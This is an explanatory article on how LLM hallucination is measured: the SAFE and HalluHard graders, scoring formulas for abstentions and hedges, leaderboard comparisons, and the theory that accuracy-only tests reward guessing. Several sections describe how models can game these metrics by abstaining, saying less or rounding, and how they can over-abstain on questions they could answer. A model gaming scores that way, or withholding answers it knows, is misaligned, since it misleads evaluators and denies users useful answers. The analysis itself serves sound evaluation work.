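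SAFE uses a model to extract the claims from an answer and check each one with five Google searches. The model collects the text snippets that Google displays and uses what it has found so far to write the next query. It then decides whether the results support the claim. This works well for facts that appear in encyclopedias. Fan and colleagues note that SAFE's companion question set, LongFact, has become easy for the same reason, and that GPT-5 models have hallucination rates as low as about 1% on it, even without web access.

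Snippets are often not enough for specialised claims, because the evidence may be in a table or a footnote. In one case, a model cited a physics review for a claim about how hypothetical particles called leptoquarks affect a rare particle decay. The review supported the claim, but SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets described the article only in general terms. A false claim can also pass if an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it.

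Another weakness of claim-based scores is that a model can improve them by saying less or sticking to safe generalities. Fan and colleagues partly address this in HalluHard by grading a random sample of five claims per response, which gives long and short answers similar weight but doesn't correct for how ambitious the claims are.

### How HalluHard works

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on programming. The legal questions come mostly from an existing verified collection. Fan and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers are little known (5 to 30 citations) and half are widely cited (more than 1,000). The medical questions come from published clinical guidelines. Experts in each field reviewed the questions.

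Each conversation has three turns. The model under test answers an opening question and then two follow-ups, each written by a second model that plays the user and responds to the conversation so far. Every question, including the follow-ups, comes with the instruction to cite sources. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues graded only 100 of the 250 conversations in each of the first three fields, but all 200 about programming.

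For law, research and medicine, the grader works through each response in four steps:

1. It extracts claims that come with a citation, and skips expressions of uncertainty.
2. It searches for the cited source, for up to five rounds, and stops early if it has enough evidence.
3. It opens web pages and PDF files in full, and selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text.
4. It decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

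Because the first step skips claims without a citation, the rate covers only statements that the model tried to support. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader looks for made-up software packages, functions and installation commands instead. One invented item fails the whole response. For example, a response would fail for calling `pandas.read_jsonl`, which doesn't exist in the Python library pandas.

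HalluHard's grader fails a citation if any detail is wrong, and a claim if the source supports only part of it. It rejected a citation of a real physics article because the model gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, although a human annotator accepted the citation. HalluHard's rates therefore include some minor errors as well as fabrications.

### How far to trust the HalluHard grader

Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to check more than 120 claims from ten responses about research. This took around ten hours, which is too slow for grading thousands of claims. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The HalluHard grader matched their consensus 87.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. On whether the source existed, all three matched the consensus between 94%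 and 98% of the time.

In a separate check of 100 legal claims, one person agreed with the grader on 94% of the sources and 86% of the support decisions. This person was reviewing decisions the grader had already made, which may have encouraged agreement.

Many of the disagreements were about how literally to read a source. For example, a model cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on teaching physics and added sample questions such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The book supports the general approach but doesn't contain those questions. The grader rejected the claim, while the human annotators accepted it. In a trademark case, the grader accepted a general rule about puns that a human annotator considered an extrapolation from the court's opinion.

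HalluHard's error rates are high enough that grading mistakes don't change the overall conclusion, but they can obscure differences between models. Fan and colleagues don't report false alarms and missed errors separately. If the grader made each kind of mistake 12% of the time, an observed rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of about 24%, and an observed rate of 84% to about 95%. The true difference would then be about 71 percentage points, compared with an observed difference of 54.

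### What HalluHard found

Fan and colleagues tested models released between August and December 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Without search, average hallucination rates ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano. They tested two models both with and without search:

| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
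|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered both averages, but GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with search on law, as did Claude Opus 4.5 on programming.

The separate checks help explain the results for research questions. With search, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims that failed the check on whether the source existed as cited fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that failed the check on support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the share fell from 28.1% to 6.4% on the first check and from 73.8% to 51.6% on the second.

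A claim that fails the first check automatically fails the second, so the figures for support include bad citations. Among claims that cited a real source, Claude Opus 4.5 misreported the source in about 74% without search and 24% with it. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the share fell only from about 64% to 48%. Search nearly eliminated bad citations for both models, but it helped Claude much more with reporting sources accurately.

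Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two models has to do with what they cite. GPT-5.2-thinking more often cited research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDF files that the models couldn't open from the search results. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. If this is right, part of the difference reflects the models' choice of sources and the limits of their search tools.

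The hallucination rate tended to rise over the three turns in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, because each response is based on the whole conversation so far. In the research conversations, 34 of the 166 incorrect references in GPT-5.2's first answers reappeared later, compared with 10 of 256 for Claude Opus 4.5, so repeated references can account for only part of the rise. In programming the rate fell, probably because the requests went from broad to narrow, such as fixing a single function.

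More reasoning helped some models and not others. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, although the medium setting did worse than the low one. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% throughout. Both models cited more sources when they reasoned more, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

Fan and colleagues also ran a separate test of 350 short questions to find out whether models invent answers or just struggle with obscure facts. Some questions were about real but little-known artworks and papers, such as the dimensions of *Surface 6* by Abir Karmakar, and others were about works that don't exist, such as *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by "Aisha K. Belmonte". Models abstained more often on the invented works and hallucinated more often about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure works appear in the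 training data just enough to prompt a guess. The models abstained far more often on these short questions than in the long HalluHard conversations.

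## How refusals and hedges change the score

Two models can give the same number of false answers and still get very different scores, because the common measures treat abstentions differently. Suppose model A gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. Model B gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 10. Under AA-Omniscience's definition, A's hallucination rate is 33% and B's is 67%.

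### The formulas

In the formulas below, c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partly correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones, and a the number of abstentions. The total number of questions is N = c + p + i + a.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (c + p + i) / N | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy | c / N | 40% | 70% |
| Wrong-answer share | i / N | 20% | 20% |
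| Error rate on attempts | i / (c + p + i) | 33% | 22% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 2c / (N + c + i) | 50% | 74% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 33% | 67% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | 20 | 50 |

SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct, so a low value for either lowers the score. SimpleQA has no label for partly correct answers, so its formula has no p term. AA-Omniscience's conditional hallucination rate excludes correct answers.

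B is more useful than A by almost any standard, since it gives 30 more right answers and the same number of wrong ones. Only the conditional rate favours A. That rate is accurate but narrow, because it covers only the questions each model failed to get right. B gave a wrong answer to 20 of 30 such questions, and A to 20 of 60.

### Ways to game each measure

Accuracy gives no credit for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Abstaining can lower the wrong-answer share, and a model that never answers gets a perfect 0%. Abstaining can also lower the error rate on attempts, because a model that answers only the question it is surest of, out of 100, will probably score 0% too.

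The F-score is harder to exploit, because a model that always abstains gets zero and a model that always guesses loses some credit for its errors. It still encourages a lot of guessing. If m is the number of questions attempted, the F-score is 2c / (N + m). Attempting one more question, with a probability q of being right, changes the expected score to (2c + 2q) / (N + m + 1), which is higher whenever q is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 60% therefore raises its expected score by giving any answer with more than a 30% chance of being right, even one that is probably wrong.

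Answering a question can never improve the conditional rate compared with abstaining. A wrong answer adds to the numerator, and a right answer takes the question out of the denominator, which also raises the rate if the model has made any errors elsewhere. If model B had abstained on 30 of the questions it answered correctly, it would have the same results as model A, and its conditional rate would fall from 67% to 33%. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a conditional rate of 100%.

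On the net score, each wrong answer cancels a right one, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 50%. A larger penalty would raise this threshold, and test designers can also tell the model what the penalty is. A model that always abstains scores zero, which would have put it fourth out of 36 models when AA-Omniscience first appeared, because only three scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider the case rare in practice, since no model they tested came close to abstaining every time.

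Vague answers can help on both of AA-Omniscience's measures. A partly correct answer, such as "25" instead of 24.8, does not lower the net score and is no worse for the conditional rate than abstaining. A model that might get the last digit wrong can therefore avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by rounding.

### A model that rarely answers

In May 2026 the Chinese lab OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) that it declined to answer the vast majority of AA-Omniscience questions and got a net score of −1. Models of similar size usually attempted a large share of the questions and scored between −70 and −89. By September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest conditional hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%.

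A net score of −1 and a conditional rate of 1% imply about one wrong answer per 100 questions and, at most, about one right answer. On the download page for this model, OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, a user asked why it was beating far larger models such as Fable and Opus 5, and offered to add the result to the model's description. OpenBMB replied that a small model can get a good rate by often declining to answer, and that the rate makes sense only alongside the answer rate and accuracy. OpenBMB had left the result out of the description for this reason.

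Abstaining, which Artificial Analysis calls "the more honest posture", is certainly better than inventing answers to most of the questions. But a model that gets one question in 100 right is no use as a source of facts, and the conditional rate alone doesn't show this. Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index includes both accuracy on AA-Omniscience, weighted at 10%, and one minus the conditional rate, weighted at 5%. A model that always abstained would get no marks for accuracy but full marks on the other component.

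### Working back from a leaderboard

Leaderboards often publish only rates, but readers can sometimes work out the underlying counts. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. On version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 68% accuracy and a net score of 46, so the model answered about 22 in every 100 questions incorrectly.

The published highlights for Gemini 4 Carbon give a net score of 54 and a conditional rate of 11%. If c is the number of right answers per 100 questions and i is the number of wrong ones, then c = 54 + i, which leaves 46 − i questions the model did not get right. The conditional rate is the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, so i = 0.11 × (46 − i). This gives about 4.6 wrong answers and 58.6 right ones.

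| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Partly right or abstained | 10 | 37 |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Error rate on attempts | 22% to 24% | 5% to 7% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Most of these figures are calculated from rounded numbers, so the counts could be off by about one, and the second column adds up to 101. The error rate on attempts is a range because the highlights don't separate partly correct answers from abstentions. The scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, both released in mid-November 2026.

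Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Wrong answers are likely to do that much harm when users can't easily check what they read. Someone who checks every answer might reasonably prefer Claude.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest conditional rate, at 4%, but is not among the top three on net score. Its net score is therefore at most 46, which means that it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. It gave about two to four wrong answers per 100 questions, at most about three fewer than Gemini 4 Carbon.

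Two real models had results similar to those of models A and B on the original AA-Omniscience. On Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in March 2026, Claude 4.5 Haiku, with reasoning turned on, got 17% of the questions right and had a conditional rate of 26%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55% right and had a conditional rate of 50%. This works out to about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions for both models.

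Press reports can turn a conditional rate into a broader claim. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported that Grok 4.20 hallucinated less than any other model tested, based on a "non-hallucination rate" of 78%, which is a conditional rate of 22%. The article explained that the figure applied only to cases where the model didn't have the answer. At that rate, a model with 30% accuracy would give about 15 wrong answers per 100 questions and one with 60% accuracy would give about 9, so the conditional rate alone can't show which model makes the fewest false statements.

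### More caution or more knowledge

A wrong-answer share can fall because a model knows more or because it abstains more. Google's move from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro looks like a clear case of more abstention. Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard shows almost the same accuracy for both, but very different conditional rates:

| Original AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3 Pro (high) | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
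| Accuracy | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 90.9% | 49.9% |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions (derived) | 40 | 22 |
| Partly right or abstained, per 100 questions (derived) | 4 | 22 |
| Net score | 16 | 33 |

The newer model gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and lost less than one right answer. The two models may differ in what they know, so this doesn't prove that each new abstention replaced an error. The net effect was still very favourable, because a model that started abstaining at random would have lost more right answers than wrong ones.

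The gain was less one-sided between two OpenAI models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test of 2,104 questions on subjects that interest many users. One question is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The answers are all in Wikipedia, but five openly available models failed every one of these questions in an early round of selection. The test's "hedging rate" is the share of questions a model did not attempt, and it does not measure expressions of doubt.

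| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempts | Not attempted | Wrong (derived) | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 77.6% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 77.0 |
| o3 | 57.0% | 58.2% | 1.9% | 41.1% | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 64.3% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 48.7% | 11.3% | 45.5% | 45.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 49.6% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 24.2 |

o3 scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on accuracy, the main measure on this test. But GPT-5 is more reliable for most purposes. It gave about 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 1.3 fewer right ones, and it scores higher on both the F-score and accuracy on attempted questions.

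Accuracy on attempted questions can also mislead. GPT-5 mini scores slightly higher on it than GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 answered more than two and a half times as many questions correctly. Of the 15 models tested, GPT-5 mini also gave wrong answers to the smallest share of questions, because it attempted less than a third of them. Gemini 3 Pro had the second-smallest share but hardly ever abstained, so its low share comes from answering many questions correctly.

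A separate FACTS test, with web search, shows how much caution can reduce the number of correct answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy on the questions it attempted, 89.7%, compared with 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini answered 83.8% of all questions correctly and Claude only 69.8%. Claude gave about 4 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 14 fewer right ones. That is a better result only if a wrong answer does nearly four times as much harm as a right one does good.

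*KGHaluBench* compares Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two small models from 2024 that are now long out of date. Each gave a response that broadly fitted the subject on 38.8% of questions. Llama abstained on 31.2% of questions and Gemma on only 2.5%, so hallucinations made up 30.0% of Llama's responses and 58.7% of Gemma's. Excluding abstentions, the rates were 43.6% and 60.2%, which narrowed the difference from 29 percentage points to 17.

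*KGHaluBench* treats the equal 38.8% as a sign of equal knowledge. This probably underestimates Llama's knowledge, since it might have correctly answered some of the questions it didn't attempt.

KGHaluBench's accuracy score gives credit for abstaining. A model can earn up to three points per question, one for each correct fact, and it gets one point for abstaining. On a test of average difficulty, a model that always abstained would score about 33%, higher than six of the 25 models in the study. GPT-5 mini abstained on half of the questions, and about a third of its 49.6% score came from those abstentions. KGHaluBench accuracy is therefore not comparable with accuracy on SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience.

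### Coverage against error

A single score describes a model at one level of caution. If a model's answers come with some measure of confidence, a tester can vary the level required before an answer counts as given, and see how the results change. In this invented example, the model answers 100 questions and attaches a probability of being right to each answer:

| Minimum confidence | Answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate on attempts | Conditional rate | F-score | Net score |
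|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 29 | 1 | 3% | 1% | 45% | 28 |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% | 9% | 60% | 40 |
| 50% | 65 | 54 | 11 | 17% | 24% | 65% | 43 |
| 30% | 80 | 60 | 20 | 25% | 50% | 67% | 40 |
| None | 100 | 63 | 37 | 37% | 100% | 63% | 26 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but the best row depends on the measure. Accuracy is highest with no minimum, the F-score with a minimum of 30%, and the net score with a minimum of 50%. The conditional rate and the error rate on attempts are lowest at 90%. A company could report a true figure from whichever row suited its marketing.

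Plotting the error rate on attempts against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. In the example, it rises from 3% at a coverage of 30% to 37% at full coverage. Its shape depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat, because withholding the least confident answers would be no better than withholding answers at random.

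Abstaining at random scores surprisingly well on some of the other measures. Suppose the model in the bottom row abstained at random half the time. On average, it would have 31.5 right answers, 18.5 wrong ones and 50 abstentions. Its wrong-answer share would halve, and its conditional rate would drop from 100% to 27%. Its error rate on attempts would stay at 37%, and its net score would fall from 26 to 13.

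One model is clearly better than another if it makes fewer errors at every level of coverage (the share of questions it answers). If each model makes fewer errors at some levels, the choice depends on how much coverage the user needs. For example, one model might be better at 40% coverage, which could suit a medical reference tool, and the other at 90%, which could suit a trivia app. Models with only one published score each are harder to compare, because the scores usually come from different levels of coverage. A fair comparison fixes either the coverage or the error rate and compares the other.

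Some researchers plot right answers against wrong ones, which shows the same trade-off. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) used such a plot in *Do I Really Know?* to compare ways of training a model to abstain. They tested small models from 2025 or earlier on trivia questions, so the exact rates are of little interest now. One common method, knowledge probing, trains a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong. With this method, Gemma-2-9B answered 64.3% of questions correctly and 6.9% incorrectly. One version of their own method, VeriFY, improved both rates, to 70.5% and 6.6%. Another version raised correct answers to 74.7% but also raised wrong answers to 10.0%, so neither version of VeriFY is better than the other on both measures.

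### Unnecessary abstention

An abstention is unnecessary, or an "over-abstention", if the model would have answered correctly. Ordinary tests can't identify these cases because they record only that the model didn't answer. A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model over-abstains. On *KGHaluBench*, GPT-oss-20B abstained on 56% of the questions and GPT-5 mini on 50%. When GPT-oss-20B did answer, it got even the basic subject wrong about half the time, so many of its abstentions were probably justified. GPT-5 mini got the subject wrong in only 8% of its answers, which makes it more likely that it could have answered more questions.

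Altinisik and colleagues estimate unnecessary abstention by comparing a model before and after a change. They count the questions that the original model answered correctly and the modified model declines. They then calculate two figures:

precision = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

recall = right answers / (right answers + unnecessary abstentions)

Precision is the same as accuracy on attempts. The harmonic mean of precision and recall, called Hallucination F1, simplifies to 2c / (2c + i + u), where u is the number of unnecessary abstentions. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score as much as an unnecessary abstention does, and abstaining on a question the original model couldn't answer doesn't lower it. SimpleQA's F-score, in contrast, falls whenever a model abstains, whether or not it could have answered correctly.

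The results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, show why the distinction matters. Self-consistency in this table means asking the model the same question several times and abstaining if the answers disagree. VeriFY trains the model to check its first answer by asking itself a related question, and to abstain if it can't answer consistently.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Unnecessary abstentions | Other abstentions | Conditional rate (derived) | Hallucination F1 |
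|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge probing | 33.5% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 38.5% | 9% | 70.5 |
| Self-consistency | 14.8% | 1.7% | 40.6% | 42.8% | 2% | 41.2 |
| VeriFY (minimal masking) | 50.0% | 13.7% | 8.3% | 28.0% | 27% | 82.0 |

The original model got 55.5% of the questions right and 40.5% wrong, which gives a conditional rate of 91%. Self-consistency cut the conditional rate to 2%, but it also discarded nearly three-quarters of the right answers. The conditional rate and Hallucination F1 rank the three methods in opposite orders.

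The estimate may overstate how much knowledge was lost, because the original model may have got some of its right answers by luck. The method also can't detect questions that the original model was already declining unnecessarily. Altinisik and colleagues note that assuming there were none gives only an upper bound on the original model's recall. Hallucination F1 is therefore suitable for comparing versions of one model, but not for ranking different models.

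To check whether a single model is too cautious, a developer can re-ask the questions it abstained on and instruct it to give its best guess. If model A, from the start of this section, gets 30 of its 40 abstentions right, it was far too cautious, since answering all 40 would have added only 10 errors. If it gets only 4 right, abstaining was sensible, even though 4 of the abstentions were unnecessary. To get those 4 right without adding many errors, the model would have needed a way to tell them apart from the other 36.

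If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, a model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. Some of the answers it withholds would have been right, so the aim should not be to eliminate unnecessary abstentions. A more useful check is to group the forced guesses by confidence. If the model gets 80% of a group right, it is probably abstaining too readily on questions in that group.

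*KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model tells the user where to find reliable information. This is clearly more helpful than a bare "I don't know", but none of the formulas above distinguish between the two.

### Scoring expressions of doubt

Hedged answers don't fit any of these formulas neatly, because each formula needs to know whether the model answered. Suppose a model gives 60 plain answers to 100 questions, of which 50 are right, and abstains on 20. It answers the other 20 with a hedge such as "I think it was 1912, but I'm not sure", and 8 of those are right. Three reasonable rules give three different results:

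| How hedged answers count | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong-answer share | Conditional rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like any other answer | 58 | 22 | 20 | 22% | 52% | 36 |
| As abstentions | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 20% | 40 |
| As correct if right, and as abstentions if wrong | 58 | 10 | 32 | 10% | 24% | 48 |

The wrong-answer share is more than twice as high under the first rule as under the other two. SimpleQA Verified follows the first rule once a model has committed to an answer. The third rule is the most generous and, like HalluScore's rule, rewards a model for hedging every answer. The second rule prevents this by giving no credit for correct hedged answers, but it therefore scores a useful lead the same as no answer.

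Reporting hedged answers separately is more informative. In the example, 83% of the plain answers (50 of 60) and 40% of the hedged ones (8 of 20) are right, so users have good reason to take the hedges seriously. If both groups were right equally often, the hedges would be uninformative. They are also uninformative when a model adds "please verify this" to every response, because there are no plain answers to compare.

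Stated probabilities would be easier to grade than verbal hedges. If a model assigns a 70% probability to each of 100 answers, about 70 of them should be right, and a tester can check this. People interpret words like "possibly" and "probably" differently. A hedge can also apply to only part of a response. For example, a model may hedge on a treaty's date but not its name.

Graders also make mistakes about whether a model has answered. In *KGHaluBench*, an automatic filter sorts responses into abstentions, hallucinations and responses that fit the subject, and it agreed with human judgement 79% of the time. The FACTS graders have an extra label, "unknown", for cases where they can't tell whether a response matches the reference answer. The label doesn't measure the model's own uncertainty. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports that adding it made the grading more accurate.

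### Which figures to publish together

The most useful results a tester can publish are the counts of correct answers, partly correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. Readers can calculate any measure in the first table from these four counts. Accuracy, the wrong-answer share and coverage are a good choice if there is room for only three percentages. They show how often the model answers correctly, how often it gives a false answer and how often it answers at all.

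Some further information is needed to interpret the counts:

- the exact instructions about guessing and abstaining;
- the rule for hedged answers, and how many there were;
- results at several levels of caution, or the whole coverage-against-error curve;
- an estimate of unnecessary abstention and the method behind it.

The error rate on attempts matters most to someone who receives an answer, because it gives the chance that the answer is wrong. A developer also needs the wrong-answer share to estimate how many false answers the system will give. At a million similar questions a month, a wrong-answer share of 5% means 50,000 false answers, whatever the error rate on attempts.

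Published counts would also make mistakes easier to spot. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard listed Claude 4.1 Opus as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, at 0%. That figure was almost certainly a missing result, because in their original paper Jackson and colleagues had reported an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8 for the model, which means about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions.

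## Why models guess, and scoring that states the cost of an error

Language models often guess when they don't know a fact, instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues trace this to two stages of development. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text, which leads it to produce false statements even if the text contains none. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, following an OpenAI preprint in September 2025.

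### Errors that start in pretraining

The preprint opens with a test from May 2025 in which DeepSeek-V3, an open model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn from other words. But birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them doesn't help a model predict another. OpenAI compares this to training an image classifier on pet photos labelled with the animals' birthdays instead of "cat" or "dog", a task no classifier could learn, however advanced.

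To turn this into a bound, OpenAI's preprint links producing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which contains only true ones, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The model "accepts" a statement if it would produce it with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then:

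rate of producing falsehoods ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, which is usually much smaller than E. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the training text.

The factor of two arises because falsehoods make up only half of the test. Suppose the model accepts 100 of 1,000 plausible falsehoods. It produces each of those 100 with a probability above 1/1,000, so together they make up more than 10% of its output. But accepting them adds only 5 percentage points to the test's error rate.

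Suppose the model also rejects true statements that make up 20% of the training text. If it is well calibrated, about 20% of its output will be statements it rejects. Most of these must be false, because there are few true statements and the model produces each rejected one at most once in 1,000 outputs. Rejecting those true statements adds 10 points to the test's error rate, for a total of 15%, and falsehoods make up about 30% of the output.

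### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that answer a question that no other example answers, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers any question can have. For birthdays, m is 364.

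If s is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, a billion training examples give a lower bound of about 19%. With a million examples, the bound is about 8%, because the third term is then nearly 12 points. The simplified result that the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts seen once therefore holds only with a lot of training data.

The errors in this bound come from facts the model has never seen, and s estimates how common those are. The bound would hold even if the model memorised every fact it has seen, including those it saw only once. This way of estimating goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species.

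Kalai and colleagues also describe a learner that comes close to the bound. It memorises every answer in the training data. On an unseen question, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. The learner is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most about s. It guesses because it imitates text in which people mostly give an answer.

The theorem assumes that all the training data is true and that each question has one right answer, written in one way. It also assumes that the answers are random and unrelated, and that users ask about each subject as often as the training data mentions it. According to OpenAI's preprint, real conditions, such as errors in the training text, would mostly raise the error rate. But some would lower it. For example, many real facts are partly predictable, such as a footballer's nationality, to which the player's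 name is often a good clue.

For chatbots, the most important assumption is calibration. Pretraining keeps the calibration error δ small, because a model that gave too much or too little probability to the statements it accepts could improve its predictions by rescaling those probabilities. Later training has other goals and can make calibration worse. The bound therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining, and it doesn't show that every chatbot must hallucinate. The preprint gives the example of a program that answers from a fixed list and a calculator, responds "I don't know" to everything else, and never makes a false statement.

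Models can also make errors when the question contains all the information they need. In the preprint's tests, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model processes text in chunks of several letters, not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models can also repeat errors from their training data, or face questions unlike anything in it.

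### Why guessing never loses under plain accuracy

Scoring models on accuracy alone works against teaching them to abstain. An abstention scores zero, while a guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of q, so guessing never lowers the expected score. OpenAI gives the example of asking a model for someone's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On 3,650 such questions, a model that knew none of the answers would score about 10 points by guessing.

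Scoring by accuracy alone can greatly distort a comparison between models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. OpenAI's newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Accuracy puts o4-mini ahead by two percentage points, but deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

With web search, a model has to guess on fewer questions, but the incentive to guess doesn't change. If a search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores at least as well as abstaining.

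### From penalty to threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with a probability q of being right has an expected score of

q − L(1 − q)

This is above zero when q(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if q is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

This t is the confidence threshold. Rearranging the formula gives the penalty that produces a chosen threshold, L = t / (1 − t).

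| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Expected score of an answer 60% likely to be right | Expected score of an answer 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

The rule is older than language models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits it to a 1970 paper by C. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Examiners have used the same idea for years. OpenAI's preprint mentions India's JEE and GATE entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, all of which deducted marks for wrong answers.

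### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues call a test an "open rubric" if the question includes the scoring rule. Moon reproduces the wording from their experiment, which tells the model to abstain if its probability of being right is below a threshold, such as 75%, and explains that an abstention will score as 75% correct. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, −3 and 0, so this scoring is equivalent to the penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

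Many hallucination tests already penalise errors without telling the model by how much. The instructions for AA-Omniscience, for instance, don't make clear whether a model should answer when it is 60% sure. OpenAI's preprint argues that when the penalty is hidden, developers have to choose between cautious and bold models, and no model will be best for every penalty. If the question states the penalty, one model can adapt to all of them.

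A stated penalty also makes the model easier to audit. A tester can raise the confidence threshold from 50% to 90% and check whether the model answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of its answers right. The preprint calls this property "behavioral calibration". It doesn't require the model to report a probability, which can sound absurd in conversation ("I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th").

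The preprint "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes using this scoring in existing tests, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model can fix bugs in real software. It argues that new hallucination tests alone would achieve little while most other tests still reward guessing.

### The experiment

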